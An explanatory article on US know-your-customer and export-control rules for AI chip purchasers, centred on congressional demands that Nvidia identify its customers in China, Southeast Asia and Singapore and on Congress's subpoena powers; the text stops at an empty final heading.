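# Know-your-customer and reporting requirements for large purchasers of AI accelerators

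## How AI chips are sold, and why governments want to know the buyers

Under know-your-customer and reporting requirements for AI accelerators, companies that sell the most powerful AI chips must find out who their buyers are and, in some cases, report their sales to a government. Most of these rules are American, and their main purpose is to keep the chips out of China. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China (the Select Committee), which investigates American competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), made a broader request. It asked Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, to name every customer in eleven Asian countries who had bought 500 or more AI chips since 2020.

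An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor used mainly to train and run AI models. The best known, such as Nvidia's H100, are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first made for video games. A GPU has thousands of small cores that do the same arithmetic at the same time, which suits most of the arithmetic in a neural network. Operators link thousands of these chips so that a whole data centre works as one computer. According to Nvidia's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2025), data-centre products brought in $115.2 billion of the company's $130.5 billion revenue in the fiscal year that ended on 26 January 2025.

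### One order, from designer to tenant

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia wants 1,000 H100s. Nvidia designs the chip, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company produces the silicon, and contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble and test the finished product. The manufacturers know they are working for Nvidia, but they do not need to know who the final buyer is.

Nvidia sells the chips to a server maker, which installs them in 125 servers, typically eight to a server. Nvidia calls the server maker a direct customer, a category that also includes distributors and system integrators (firms that assemble complete computer systems for others). Nvidia knows the server maker's name from the invoice. The server maker sells the servers to a distributor, which sells them to the Malaysian company, which Nvidia calls an indirect customer. The distributor therefore knows the Malaysian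 company's name, but the server maker and Nvidia may not. The Malaysian company rents the servers to tenants, who log in over the internet. It has a contract with each tenant and knows at least who pays. But if a tenant resells its computing time, the Malaysian company may not know whose models are running in its data centre.

Many orders bypass server makers. Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026), part of the next year's annual report, lists cloud providers and AI model makers among its direct customers. Nvidia also knows more than its invoices record, because its engineers help cloud companies and large enterprises plan their systems before they buy. Caro (2026) argues in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* that Nvidia's business never required it to know where its chips ended up. Nvidia can know a good deal about large projects and still, export rules aside, sell to a server maker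 without recording who will own the servers.

### Buyer, billed party, consignee and end user

"Customer" can therefore mean several parties. The buyer signs the purchase contract. The billed party, often another office of the same corporate group, gets the invoice. The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that finally receives the exported goods, not a freight forwarder that passes them on. The end user is the party that uses the goods. In the Malaysian order, a purchasing subsidiary might sign the contract and a finance office in Singapore might pay, while the ultimate consignee would be the company that runs the data centre.

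The end user is harder to identify when chips are rented, because the term could mean either the company that operates the servers or the tenant whose models run on them. US regulators have responded by giving tenants their own label. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a January 2026 rule with separate restrictions on "IaaS remote end users", where IaaS (infrastructure as a service) means renting computers over a network. Labels also matter in enforcement. In one case in the guide, prosecutors accuse an exporter of listing freight forwarders as ultimate consignees.

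Nvidia's accounts show that chips are often billed to one country and shipped to another. In fiscal 2025 the company billed $23.7 billion, or 18% of its revenue, to customers in Singapore, up from $2.3 billion two years earlier. Shipments to Singapore came to less than 2% of revenue. Nvidia explained that customers "use Singapore to centralize invoicing" and that the products almost always go elsewhere. Two percent of revenue is about $2.6 billion, so at least $21 billion of the goods billed to Singapore went to other countries.

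In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, Nvidia switched from sorting its revenue by billing address to sorting it by the location of the customer's headquarters. It also recalculated earlier years, so readers can compare the two methods for the same sales.

| Nvidia revenue, fiscal 2025 ($ billion) | By billing location | By customer headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | no separate line |
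| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 |
| Total | 130.5 | 130.5 |

The change added almost $8 billion to the reported total for China, though the shipments themselves were the same. Customers headquartered in Singapore now fall under "Other", so they account for at most $4.4 billion of the sales. Most of the sales billed to Singapore must therefore have been billed to offices of foreign companies.

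Knowing where a buyer is headquartered does not identify the end user either. Many large server makers are Taiwanese, but Nvidia estimates that 76% of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers came from end customers in the United States and Europe, and the rest from end customers elsewhere.

In a letter of 2 December 2026 from the Senate Finance Committee (2026), the senior Democrats on that committee and on the banking committee asked Nvidia why it had changed its method for the Singapore figures, who its Singapore customers were and where their chips had gone. They raised the possibility that Singapore had served as a transshipment hub, a place goods pass through on the way to another destination. The annual report is weak evidence for that, because by Nvidia's account few of the goods went to Singapore. It does show that chips were often invoiced in one place and shipped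 to another, which could happen because a buyer has an ordinary regional finance office or because it has something to hide.

### Export controls on chips since 2022

The United States restricts who may have AI chips such as the H100, which gives its government a reason to find out who buys them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the restrictions in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item, the country of destination, the end user and the end use. The EAR apply to shipments from the United States, re-exports between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. They also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Selling a server built in Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia can therefore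 require an American licence.

The controls on AI chips began in August 2022, when the US government told Nvidia that it would need licences to send its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia. BIS followed with general rules on 7 October 2022 and revised them a year later. The 2023 revision extended the licence requirement to many more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It also covered sales to any company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. After that, a seller had to know who owned the buyer, as well as where the chips were going, to tell whether a sale was lawful.

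To decide which chips fall under the rules, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because each operation combines a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers involved. TPP is totalled over all the processing units on the chip. The most powerful server version of the H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, counting multiplications and additions separately, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,800. According to the law firm Cleary, the most tightly controlled class covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in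 square millimetres. The lower TPP limit stops buyers from getting round the rule by using larger numbers of small, efficient chips.

Policy has since both tightened and loosened. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world. On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence even for the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, and Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In May BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion framework. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chip exports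 to China. This relaxed the rules, but Morrison Foerster point out that the conditions include customer screening and know-your-customer procedures. Sellers have more checking to do under such a policy than under a complete ban, because they have to determine which Chinese buyers they may ship to.

The latest step is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in effect since 19 November 2026. It formally rescinds the diffusion framework and requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the agency judges to "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Diversion is the movement of chips to an unauthorised destination or user. It can happen at any handover in the Malaysian order, and the parties further up the chain may never learn of it. Nvidia's chief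 executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. Caro recounts that on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that smuggling does occur and that the supply chain is "complicated and vast".

The November 2026 rule also covers remote access, in which a customer uses chips over a network without taking possession of them. A Chinese company that rents H100s in Malaysia imports nothing, and it was uncertain how far export law covered the arrangement. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would expressly bring remote access under ECRA. BIS has now regulated it through exports of the chips themselves, making the exporter's obligations depend on who rents the computing power, the party furthest from the exporter in the chain. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU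 Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power, equal to about 760 H100s, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country.

The case for these controls rests on national security. Morrison Foerster describe the aim as limiting Chinese companies' ability to obtain the computing power for frontier AI, which has military as well as civilian uses. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the November rule, calling the most advanced chips "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Nvidia has told its investors that the controls have already harmed its competitive position. This dispute is about whether to have controls at all, but once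 controls depend on who owns and uses the chips, someone has to identify those owners and users.

### Know your customer

The phrase "know your customer" (KYC) comes from banking, where governments introduced such checks mainly to fight money laundering. A bank first identifies the customer from documents. If the customer is a company, the bank also identifies the people behind it. Under a 2016 US Treasury rule, these are anyone who owns 25% or more of the company and one person who controls it. The bank then monitors the account for payments that do not fit the customer's stated business and reports suspicious ones to the authorities.

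For AI chips, KYC means the checks a seller makes to establish who a buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods. Identification and ownership checks transfer easily from banking. A seller should be suspicious if a trading company founded last month orders 1,000 accelerators and has no data centre, just as a bank would be if a million dollars suddenly appeared in a student's account. Monitoring is harder to transfer, because a bank sees every payment through the accounts it holds, whereas a chip seller usually doesn't know what happens to the chips after delivery. A company that rents out chips is more like a bank, since it deals with its customers continuously. Under the November 2026 rule, both data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from Country Group D:5 or Macau.

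A seller that only has to check its customers decides whether to go ahead and keeps the results in its own files, so the government does not receive the buyers' names. Under a standing duty to report sales, the seller gives the government those names at regular intervals or after particular transactions, whether or not anyone suspects the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security attached such a duty to its new requirement for the five countries, where chips for American-owned companies need no licence if the sellers meet certain reporting requirements.

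The Select Committee's request of April 2025 was a one-off demand for past records, not either of these. It placed no obligation on Nvidia's future sales. The senators' letter of December 2026 was also a one-off demand for past records. Such a demand can recover only what the company wrote down at the time. If Nvidia's records for the Malaysian order end with the server maker, the committee will get no buyer's name beyond that.

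## The 2025 request for every buyer of 500 or more chips

The Select Committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, made the request in a letter to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 16 April 2025. The letter asked Nvidia to answer by 30 April but was not a subpoena. On the same day, the committee published a report on DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose AI model had startled the industry in January. Claims Journal reported that DeepSeek said it had trained the model for $5.6 million, far less than its American competitors spend. The lawmakers suspected that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips, and they wanted to know who could have supplied them.

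### What the letter asked for

The committee's letter asked Nvidia for a list of customers, its communications with DeepSeek, and its contracts with "any PRC entity prohibited or restricted by the US government" (People's Republic of China), according to *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mintz. The communications and contracts concerned Chinese organisations already under suspicion or restriction, while the customer list would include many companies that nobody had accused of anything.

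The terms of the list appear in Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China*. The committee asked about every customer in China or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) that had acquired more than 499 AI GPUs or accelerators since the beginning of 2020. For each one it wanted:

- the customer's name, covering both the purchaser and the end user
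- the types of chip and the quantities
- the dates of the transactions
- the stated final destination.

ASEAN then had ten members: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. (Timor-Leste joined that October.) With China, that makes eleven countries. The lawmakers singled out Malaysia and Singapore. Taiwan, where many server makers have their headquarters, was not among the eleven.

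That omission matters for an order like the Malaysian cloud company's 1,000 H100s. Nvidia could take the chip type, quantity and date from its invoice, but it would know the end user and destination only from what the server maker or distributor had told it. If the server maker is Taiwanese, Nvidia's direct customer is outside the eleven countries, and the order belongs on the list only if "customer" includes companies that buy Nvidia's chips from someone else. The committee probably meant to include them, since it asked for end users. Even then, the "stated" destination is only what the buyer declared, and a smuggler would lie about it.

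The count covered all the chips a customer had acquired over more than five years, so small, regular purchases could add up to 500. A company that had bought one eight-chip server a month since January 2020 would have reached that threshold in March 2025.

Reports differ on which chips counted. Shanthi M (2025), in *Nvidia Faces House Panel Probe Over Alleged Supply To China's DeepSeek*, limits the list to Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations. Hopper chips, such as the H100, reached customers only in 2022, so the list would be empty for its first two years. Tom's Hardware's wording would also include the older A100, which fits the start date better.

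Most sales to Chinese customers needed no licence before the controls of August 2022, which came about halfway through the period. After that, Nvidia could still sell China weaker chips designed to stay within the limits. Sales to Malaysia and Singapore generally needed no licence throughout the period, unless the buyer had a Chinese parent company. Being on the list would therefore not have been a sign of wrongdoing.

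Old sales records could still help an investigator by showing which customers were new. *Letter to Committee Chairs Convene Nvidia Chip Diversion Hearing* describes smugglers who founded a company right after the 2022 controls, bought Nvidia products through it and shipped them illegally to China using Malaysian freight carriers. They now face federal criminal charges. Such a company would stand out on a list that starts in 2020 because it had bought nothing before the controls.

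### DeepSeek's chips and the Singapore connection

The House Select Committee on China began its case with the number of chips DeepSeek seemed to have. In *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), which announced its report, the committee put the number at over 60,000 and said the chips "may have been obtained in circumvention of U.S. export controls". The figure came from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research company. Tom's Hardware gives the breakdown, which is easier to judge alongside the dates of the controls.

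| Chip | SemiAnalysis estimate for DeepSeek | Sales to China needed a licence from |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | August 2022 |
| H100 | 10,000 | August 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | April 2025 |

DeepSeek could have lawfully bought all 40,000 H800s and H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, before the dates in the table. It could also have got its A100s from someone who bought them before August 2022. The H100s are the hardest to explain, because that chip had barely reached the market when the controls began. Unless DeepSeek was using them in data centres outside China, someone probably broke the rules to supply them. So even if the estimate is right, it is clear evidence of a breach for only about a sixth of the chips.

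Singapore was the suspected route. According to FDD's *Probing DeepSeek's Success, House Select Committee on China Opens Investigation into Nvidia* (2025), a brief from a Washington research institute, the committee cited a Reuters report that Singaporean authorities had arrested three people accused of selling advanced Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The lawmakers also cited Nvidia's accounts, which showed Singapore's share of revenue rising from 5% in mid-fiscal 2023 to 18% in fiscal 2025. Those percentages are based on billing addresses, although Tom's Hardware describes the increase as a rise in shipments.

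In a letter of January 2025, the House Select Committee on China noted that Singapore had accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter, even though most of the shipments went to users elsewhere. The committee wanted strict licensing for countries like Singapore unless they were willing to crack down on transshipment. The arrests were better evidence than the billing figures because they involved actual chips and sellers, but they could not show how many other chips had taken the same route. A list of buyers with quantities and destinations might have shown that.

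### Nvidia's reply and the records it produced

Nvidia responded to the suspicion on the day of the letter, in a statement that Tom's Hardware printed. "We follow the government's directions to the letter," it said. It added that its exports were sales to "well-known companies worldwide" and that "if the government felt otherwise, it would instruct us". Nvidia said its Singapore revenue reflected billing addresses, often those of American customers' subsidiaries, and that the products went to other places, "including the United States and Taiwan, not to China".

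Nvidia's later accounts, which sort customers by headquarters, support the point about subsidiaries. The claim about destinations is weaker, because chips shipped to a server maker in Taiwan may later be sent elsewhere. A seller also cannot rely solely on the government's instructions, because whether a sale needs a licence can depend on who owns the buyer. The statement named no customers.

Nvidia did hand over records about DeepSeek. On 28 January 2026 Moolenaar described some of them in a letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (House Select Committee on China, 2026). He quoted Nvidia documents on an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", through which Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently. Nvidia had also proposed packaging DeepSeek's model as a product for its own business customers. According to one internal report, DeepSeek-V3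 needed only 2.788 million hours of H800 time for its full training, about what 2,000 chips provide in 58 days.

The records quoted in the letter describe technical help with the H800, a chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. None of them show DeepSeek receiving smuggled chips. The training figure does not show how many chips DeepSeek owned, since a company also needs chips for experiments and for serving users.

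Moolenaar conceded that when Nvidia gave this help, DeepSeek was on no American blacklist and there was no public sign that it was a military contractor. Chinese military institutions reportedly adopted its models later. If even Nvidia could not rule out military use, he argued, the government needed strict licensing for chip sales to China, even if that meant no H200s (an improved version of the H100) went there at all. His argument also weakens the case for relying on customer lists, because Nvidia knew who DeepSeek was, and in Moolenaar's view that knowledge had not kept the technology from the military. His example is not quite a case of chips reaching the wrong user, though, because DeepSeek gives its models away, and a military hospital can run one without getting any chips from DeepSeek.

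It is unclear whether Nvidia delivered the customer list. Neither Moolenaar's letter nor the committee's November and December 2026 announcements about Nvidia mention it. The committee may have received the list in confidence, received part of it, or dropped the request.

### The demands of November and December 2026

Congress turned its attention back to Nvidia's customers after newspapers reported in late October and November 2026 that US officials suspected a former executive of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang had had a relationship with her. China denies that she is a spy, and Huang has said that he does not believe she is one. Congress was also interested in Megaspeed itself, because it had acquired nearly $12 billion of Nvidia's chips between March 2024 and June 2025, according to the Senate Finance Committee.

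The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to it. A month earlier, the Select Committee had asked Nvidia to identify every large customer in Singapore, so a complete answer should have included Megaspeed.

Huang stepped down as chief executive on 12 November, the finance chief Colette Kress took over in the interim, and the board reinstated him on 23 November, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026). *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, seems to put the resignation a week later. The earlier date is right, since two congressional letters of 12 November already refer to him as the former chief executive. He was back in the job when he testified in December.

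| Date (2026) | From | To | What they wanted | Customer names? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Three Republican House chairmen | Huang, Nvidia's general counsel and a Commerce under secretary | Appearances before Congress | No |
| 12 November | Senior Democrats on the two tax-writing committees | Commerce Department | Preservation of records on Nvidia | Only those in licence files |
| 19 November | Two House Democrats | Commerce Department | Answers and documents on Nvidia's influence over the Megaspeed inquiry | No |
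| 2 December | Senior Democrats on the Senate finance and banking committees | Nvidia | Customers, revenue and destinations for sales billed to Singapore | Yes, for Singapore |

Moolenaar and the chairmen of the House foreign affairs and intelligence committees asked Huang, general counsel Tim Teter and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler to appear as witnesses (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang*, 2026). They also urged Congress to immediately pass four bills on chip exports, including a remote-access bill the House had approved in January. Witnesses can explain what they knew and when, which sales records can't, but those records would better show who bought 500 chips in 2023.

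Two other letters went to the Commerce Department. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal asked it to preserve its records on Nvidia's export licence applications and its communications with the company. The letter, from the Senate Finance Committee (2026), noted that destroying records to obstruct an investigation can bring up to 20 years in prison, and cited a newspaper report that the department had approved sales to Chinese companies with no physical presence at their listed addresses. If the report is right, the government approved those sales even though it already had the buyers' names, so more names from Nvidia would not have fixed the problem.

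The House Democrats Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked the Commerce Department to answer by 1 December whether it had let Nvidia interfere with its investigation of Megaspeed. A Commerce official told Reuters that Nvidia had contacted the investigators directly in August 2025 and asked to meet one of them. BIS replied that it "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book", and Nvidia said it consults officials to answer their questions and ask for guidance.

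The senators' letter of 2 December is the closest successor to the 2025 request. It asks Nvidia to name each of its customers in Singapore, with a main contact and the revenue from each. It sets no minimum purchase, so a company that bought a handful of chips would be listed along with Megaspeed. But it covers one country instead of eleven and doesn't ask how many chips each customer bought.

The letter also separates buyers from destinations. The senators asked where the goods billed to Singapore went, but only by product and country, so they could learn that a certain value of H100s went to Malaysia without learning whose they were. The 2025 list would have put each customer's name next to its stated destination and included the end user. The senators asked for country figures partly because they were also investigating tax and wanted to know whether Nvidia's filings showed where it really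 earned the revenue. They signed as incoming chairs of their committees and set a deadline of 14 December.

### What Huang and Teter told Congress

On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." House members had questioned him for more than 11 hours two days earlier (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (NPR, 2026) reports that his Senate testimony was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers were taking Nvidia's advanced chips to China. In May 2025 he had said that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion.

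Huang's position on Nvidia's own role in the smuggling had changed less. According to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he told the senators that the company had not knowingly diverted its technology or broken export controls, and that it had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Nvidia and the Justice Department were both still looking into the matter.

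Both statements can be true if "no evidence" in 2025 meant no evidence that Nvidia had confirmed for itself. The earlier statement is hard to defend as a description of what was publicly known. Singapore had arrested three people by then, which is some evidence even though an arrest is not a conviction, and the Select Committee had raised the case in its April letter to Huang. Huang denied that his earlier statements had misled investors. EconoTimes' *Jensen Huang Says Computers Carrying NVIDIA Chips May Have Reached China* (2026) adds that he has until 10 December to confirm that he has passed on to Nvidia a directive to preserve records. This directive covers Nvidia's own records, which any customer list would have to come from, whereas Wyden and Neal had asked the Commerce Department to keep its files.

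Teter's testimony reveals more about how Nvidia used what it knew. He answered questions under oath on 2 December, and the House chairmen released the transcript five days later. Teter testified that he had told Huang "right away" about a decision in 2025 to block sales to Megaspeed, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). Huang had told the committees the day before that he learned of it "quite a bit later". The date of the block is also uncertain. The senators' letter puts it in June 2025, but Teter dates his instruction to October, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the Republican majority.

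According to the same summary, Teter indicated that Nvidia may not have told the server makers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia about the sales block. If so, a server maker could have kept supplying Megaspeed, unaware that Nvidia had refused to. Customer checks are of limited use to a company that sells through others unless it tells them which customers it has turned away. Teter also indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to confirm the location of up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling.

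The chairmen said the interview raised "real questions" about whether Nvidia had "maintained basic export control compliance systems". The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026) includes an excerpt in which Moolenaar asks Teter whether he is surprised that the media know more about Nvidia's customers than the company does. The committee, which has been pressing for tighter controls, chose the excerpts, so they are not a neutral sample of the 183-page transcript.

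Some of the testimony concerned H200 sales to China under the case-by-case policy of January 2026. According to the Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter said that Kessler had sent him draft security conditions for the sales and that he had passed them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested changes. Chinese companies also asked Nvidia to sell through two intermediaries that press reports had described as possible smuggling fronts. When the committee asked about those reports, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) notes that Teter did not know of any checks Nvidia had made inside China on where the H200s had ended up.

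Teter's doubt makes some sense if the aim is to keep chips out of China, since these were licensed to go there. But the H200 rule also requires exporters to certify that no military end user will use the chips, which they can hardly do without knowing which Chinese company has them.

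## Whether Congress can compel a company to hand over its customer list

Nvidia could lawfully have ignored the Select Committee's April 2025 letter. To compel an answer, the committee would have needed a subpoena, a formal order to produce documents or testify. Its chairman had the power to issue one, and a subpoena for Nvidia's sales records would probably have survived a court challenge. But enforcing it would have been slow if Nvidia had been determined to resist.

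### From a letter to a contempt charge

Most inquiries never reach that point. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a guide for members of Congress and their staff, committees usually begin by asking for documents, and many recipients hand over some or all of them. Refusing a letter carries no legal penalty, but a wilfully false statement to a committee investigation can bring up to five years in prison, even if the person was not under oath. So Nvidia could have declined to name its customers, but it would have risked prosecution if it had deliberately left Megaspeed off a list it called complete.

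In a preservation demand, Congress asks a company to keep records without requiring it to hand them over. The demand is backed mainly by obstruction law, which makes it a crime to destroy, alter or conceal documents "corruptly" in order to impede a congressional inquiry. A company that deletes its sales records after receiving such a demand will find it hard to claim it did so innocently.

A subpoena creates a legal duty to comply. If the recipient still refuses, the House can try to enforce it in several ways.

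| Method | Who has to act | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal contempt | The House votes, then the Justice Department prosecutes | A fine and up to a year in prison |
| Civil suit | The House or its leaders authorise a suit, then a federal court rules | A court order to hand over the documents |
| Inherent contempt | The House sends its Sergeant at Arms to arrest the witness | Detention until the witness complies or that Congress ends |

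Criminal contempt works mainly as a threat, since a conviction does not by itself produce any documents. In the 1990s the threat was enough to make the White House hand over disputed papers about its travel office on the day the House was due to vote on a contempt resolution. But the Justice Department maintains that it can decide whether to prosecute, and an administration that sympathised with a company might decline to. Neither chamber has used inherent contempt since the 1930s.

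A civil suit is the most likely way to get the records, because a judge can order the company to hand them over and punish it if it doesn't. A statute allows the Senate to bring such suits. The House has no such statute and relies on court decisions. In 2020 the full federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the House had standing to sue over a subpoena to Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel. A three-judge panel of the same court then held that the House had no legal right to bring the suit. The court withdrew the panel's ruling after the two sides settled, which left open whether the House has that right.

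A company usually can't ask a court to cancel a congressional subpoena in advance. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), an organisation sued to stop a Senate subcommittee from getting its records from its bank. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which protects legislators from lawsuits over their legislative work, barred the suit. A company that objects to a subpoena therefore has to refuse to comply, wait for Congress to act, and then raise its objections as a defence. Its executives risk prosecution without knowing whether a court will accept those objections.

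Customers might also be able to sue the company that holds their records. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have been more willing to hear a suit against a third party that holds the plaintiff's records, as long as the plaintiff doesn't sue the committee's members. A cloud company in Singapore might therefore sue Nvidia to stop it from handing over the cloud company's purchase details. But these cases usually involve neutral record-holders such as banks and accountants, whereas Nvidia was itself under investigation.

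### Who can issue the subpoena

The House Select Committee on the CCP can issue subpoenas without going through a standing committee. The U.S. House of Representatives created it in *H. Res. 11* (2023) with the powers of a standing committee, except the authority to act on bills, and renewed it in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025) confirms that it can subpoena testimony and documents. The committee's *Rules of the Select Committee* delegate that power to the chair without requiring a vote or the other party's consent.

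John Moolenaar could therefore have followed the April 2025 letter with a subpoena on his own authority. Raja Krishnamoorthi's signature showed that both parties supported the request, but as the senior minority member he had no subpoena power. The committee's rules let the senior minority member insist on choosing at least one witness for a hearing.

No subpoena to Nvidia for its customer list is publicly known, but one could exist, because House rules don't require committees to announce their subpoenas, according to the Congressional Research Service. The House renewed the committee only for the current Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027, and told it to deliver its findings by 31 December 2026. If Nvidia refused a subpoena issued this month, the committee could cease to exist before a court heard the case.

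The senators who wrote to Nvidia on 2 December 2026 had no power to compel an answer at the time, but they expect to chair their committees from January. Even then, they may need Republican support to issue subpoenas. When the Congressional Research Service surveyed the rules in March 2026, the only Senate bodies that let a chair issue a subpoena without the senior minority member's consent were the homeland security committee and its investigations subcommittee.

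### Purpose, pertinence and jurisdiction

The Constitution does not mention a power to investigate, but courts infer one from Congress's power to make laws, since legislators need information to legislate well. A subpoena must therefore have a valid legislative purpose, and committees rarely fail this test.

In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), a Senate committee was investigating Attorney General Harry Daugherty's failure to prosecute people involved in the Teapot Dome oil scandal. His brother, a private citizen, refused to testify. A lower court sided with the brother, reasoning that the Senate was really putting the attorney general on trial. The Supreme Court reversed, saying that the running of the Justice Department was a subject "on which legislation could be had" and presuming that the Senate wanted the information for that purpose. In *Eastland*, the Court added that a valid inquiry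 may lead up "blind alleys" and needs no "predictable end result".

Chip exports easily meet this test because Congress wrote the Export Control Reform Act and can amend it. In November 2026 the House Select Committee on China was promoting four bills on the subject: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the Remote Access Security Act. Knowing who buys chips in Singapore would help legislators decide whether sales there should need a licence. The Select Committee can't pass bills itself, but it investigates on behalf of the House, which can.

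The information must also be pertinent to the inquiry. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), a labour organiser answered questions about himself before the House Un-American Activities Committee but refused to identify former associates as Communists. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction for contempt because the committee had not made clear what it was investigating or how the questions related to that subject. The Court also said that Congress has no power to "expose for the sake of exposure".

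If Nvidia objected, Moolenaar could meet the pertinence test by explaining how the customer records relate to the committee's investigation. For customers in Singapore, he could point to the arrests of people accused of selling chips to DeepSeek. A company in Brunei that bought chips in 2020 would require more explanation. He could argue that smugglers change routes when one country tightens its checks, and that the committee needs sales records from before the controls to see how trade changed.

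A committee must also stay within the subject its chamber assigned it. The closest precedent is *United States v. Rumely* (1953). Edward Rumely, secretary of a group that sold political books, refused to give a House committee the names of people who had bought them in bulk. An appeals court overturned his conviction for contempt, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision. The House had told the committee to investigate "lobbying activities", which the Supreme Court took to mean direct approaches to Congress, not attempts to influence the public through books. It chose this narrow reading partly to avoid deciding whether the demand violated freedom of speech.

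*Rumely* would probably not help Nvidia much. Buying accelerators is not political speech, so a court would have less reason to read the committee's mandate narrowly. The mandate is also broad, covering the "economic, technological, security, and ideological threats" that the Chinese Communist Party poses to the United States and its allies. Nvidia could object that most customers in the Philippines have no ties to the party, but the committee wanted the list partly to find out which buyers had them.

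### Why the stricter test for presidents does not apply

In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Supreme Court considered subpoenas from three House committees for Donald Trump's personal financial records, which his banks and accountants held. The Court told judges to look more closely than usual at such a demand. They should consider:

- whether Congress could get the information elsewhere
- whether the subpoena is broader than Congress reasonably needs
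- how good Congress's evidence of a legislative purpose is
- how much of a burden the subpoena places on the president.

The 500-chip request might have been hard to justify under this test, because the Commerce Department could have supplied some of the information and the committee could have managed with fewer countries or years. But the Court adopted the test because Congress might use subpoenas to gain an advantage over the president, who heads a rival branch of government. That concern doesn't apply to a private company like Nvidia. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the stricter considerations seem tailored to presidential records and that nothing in the opinion signals a change for other investigations.

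### Nvidia's best objections

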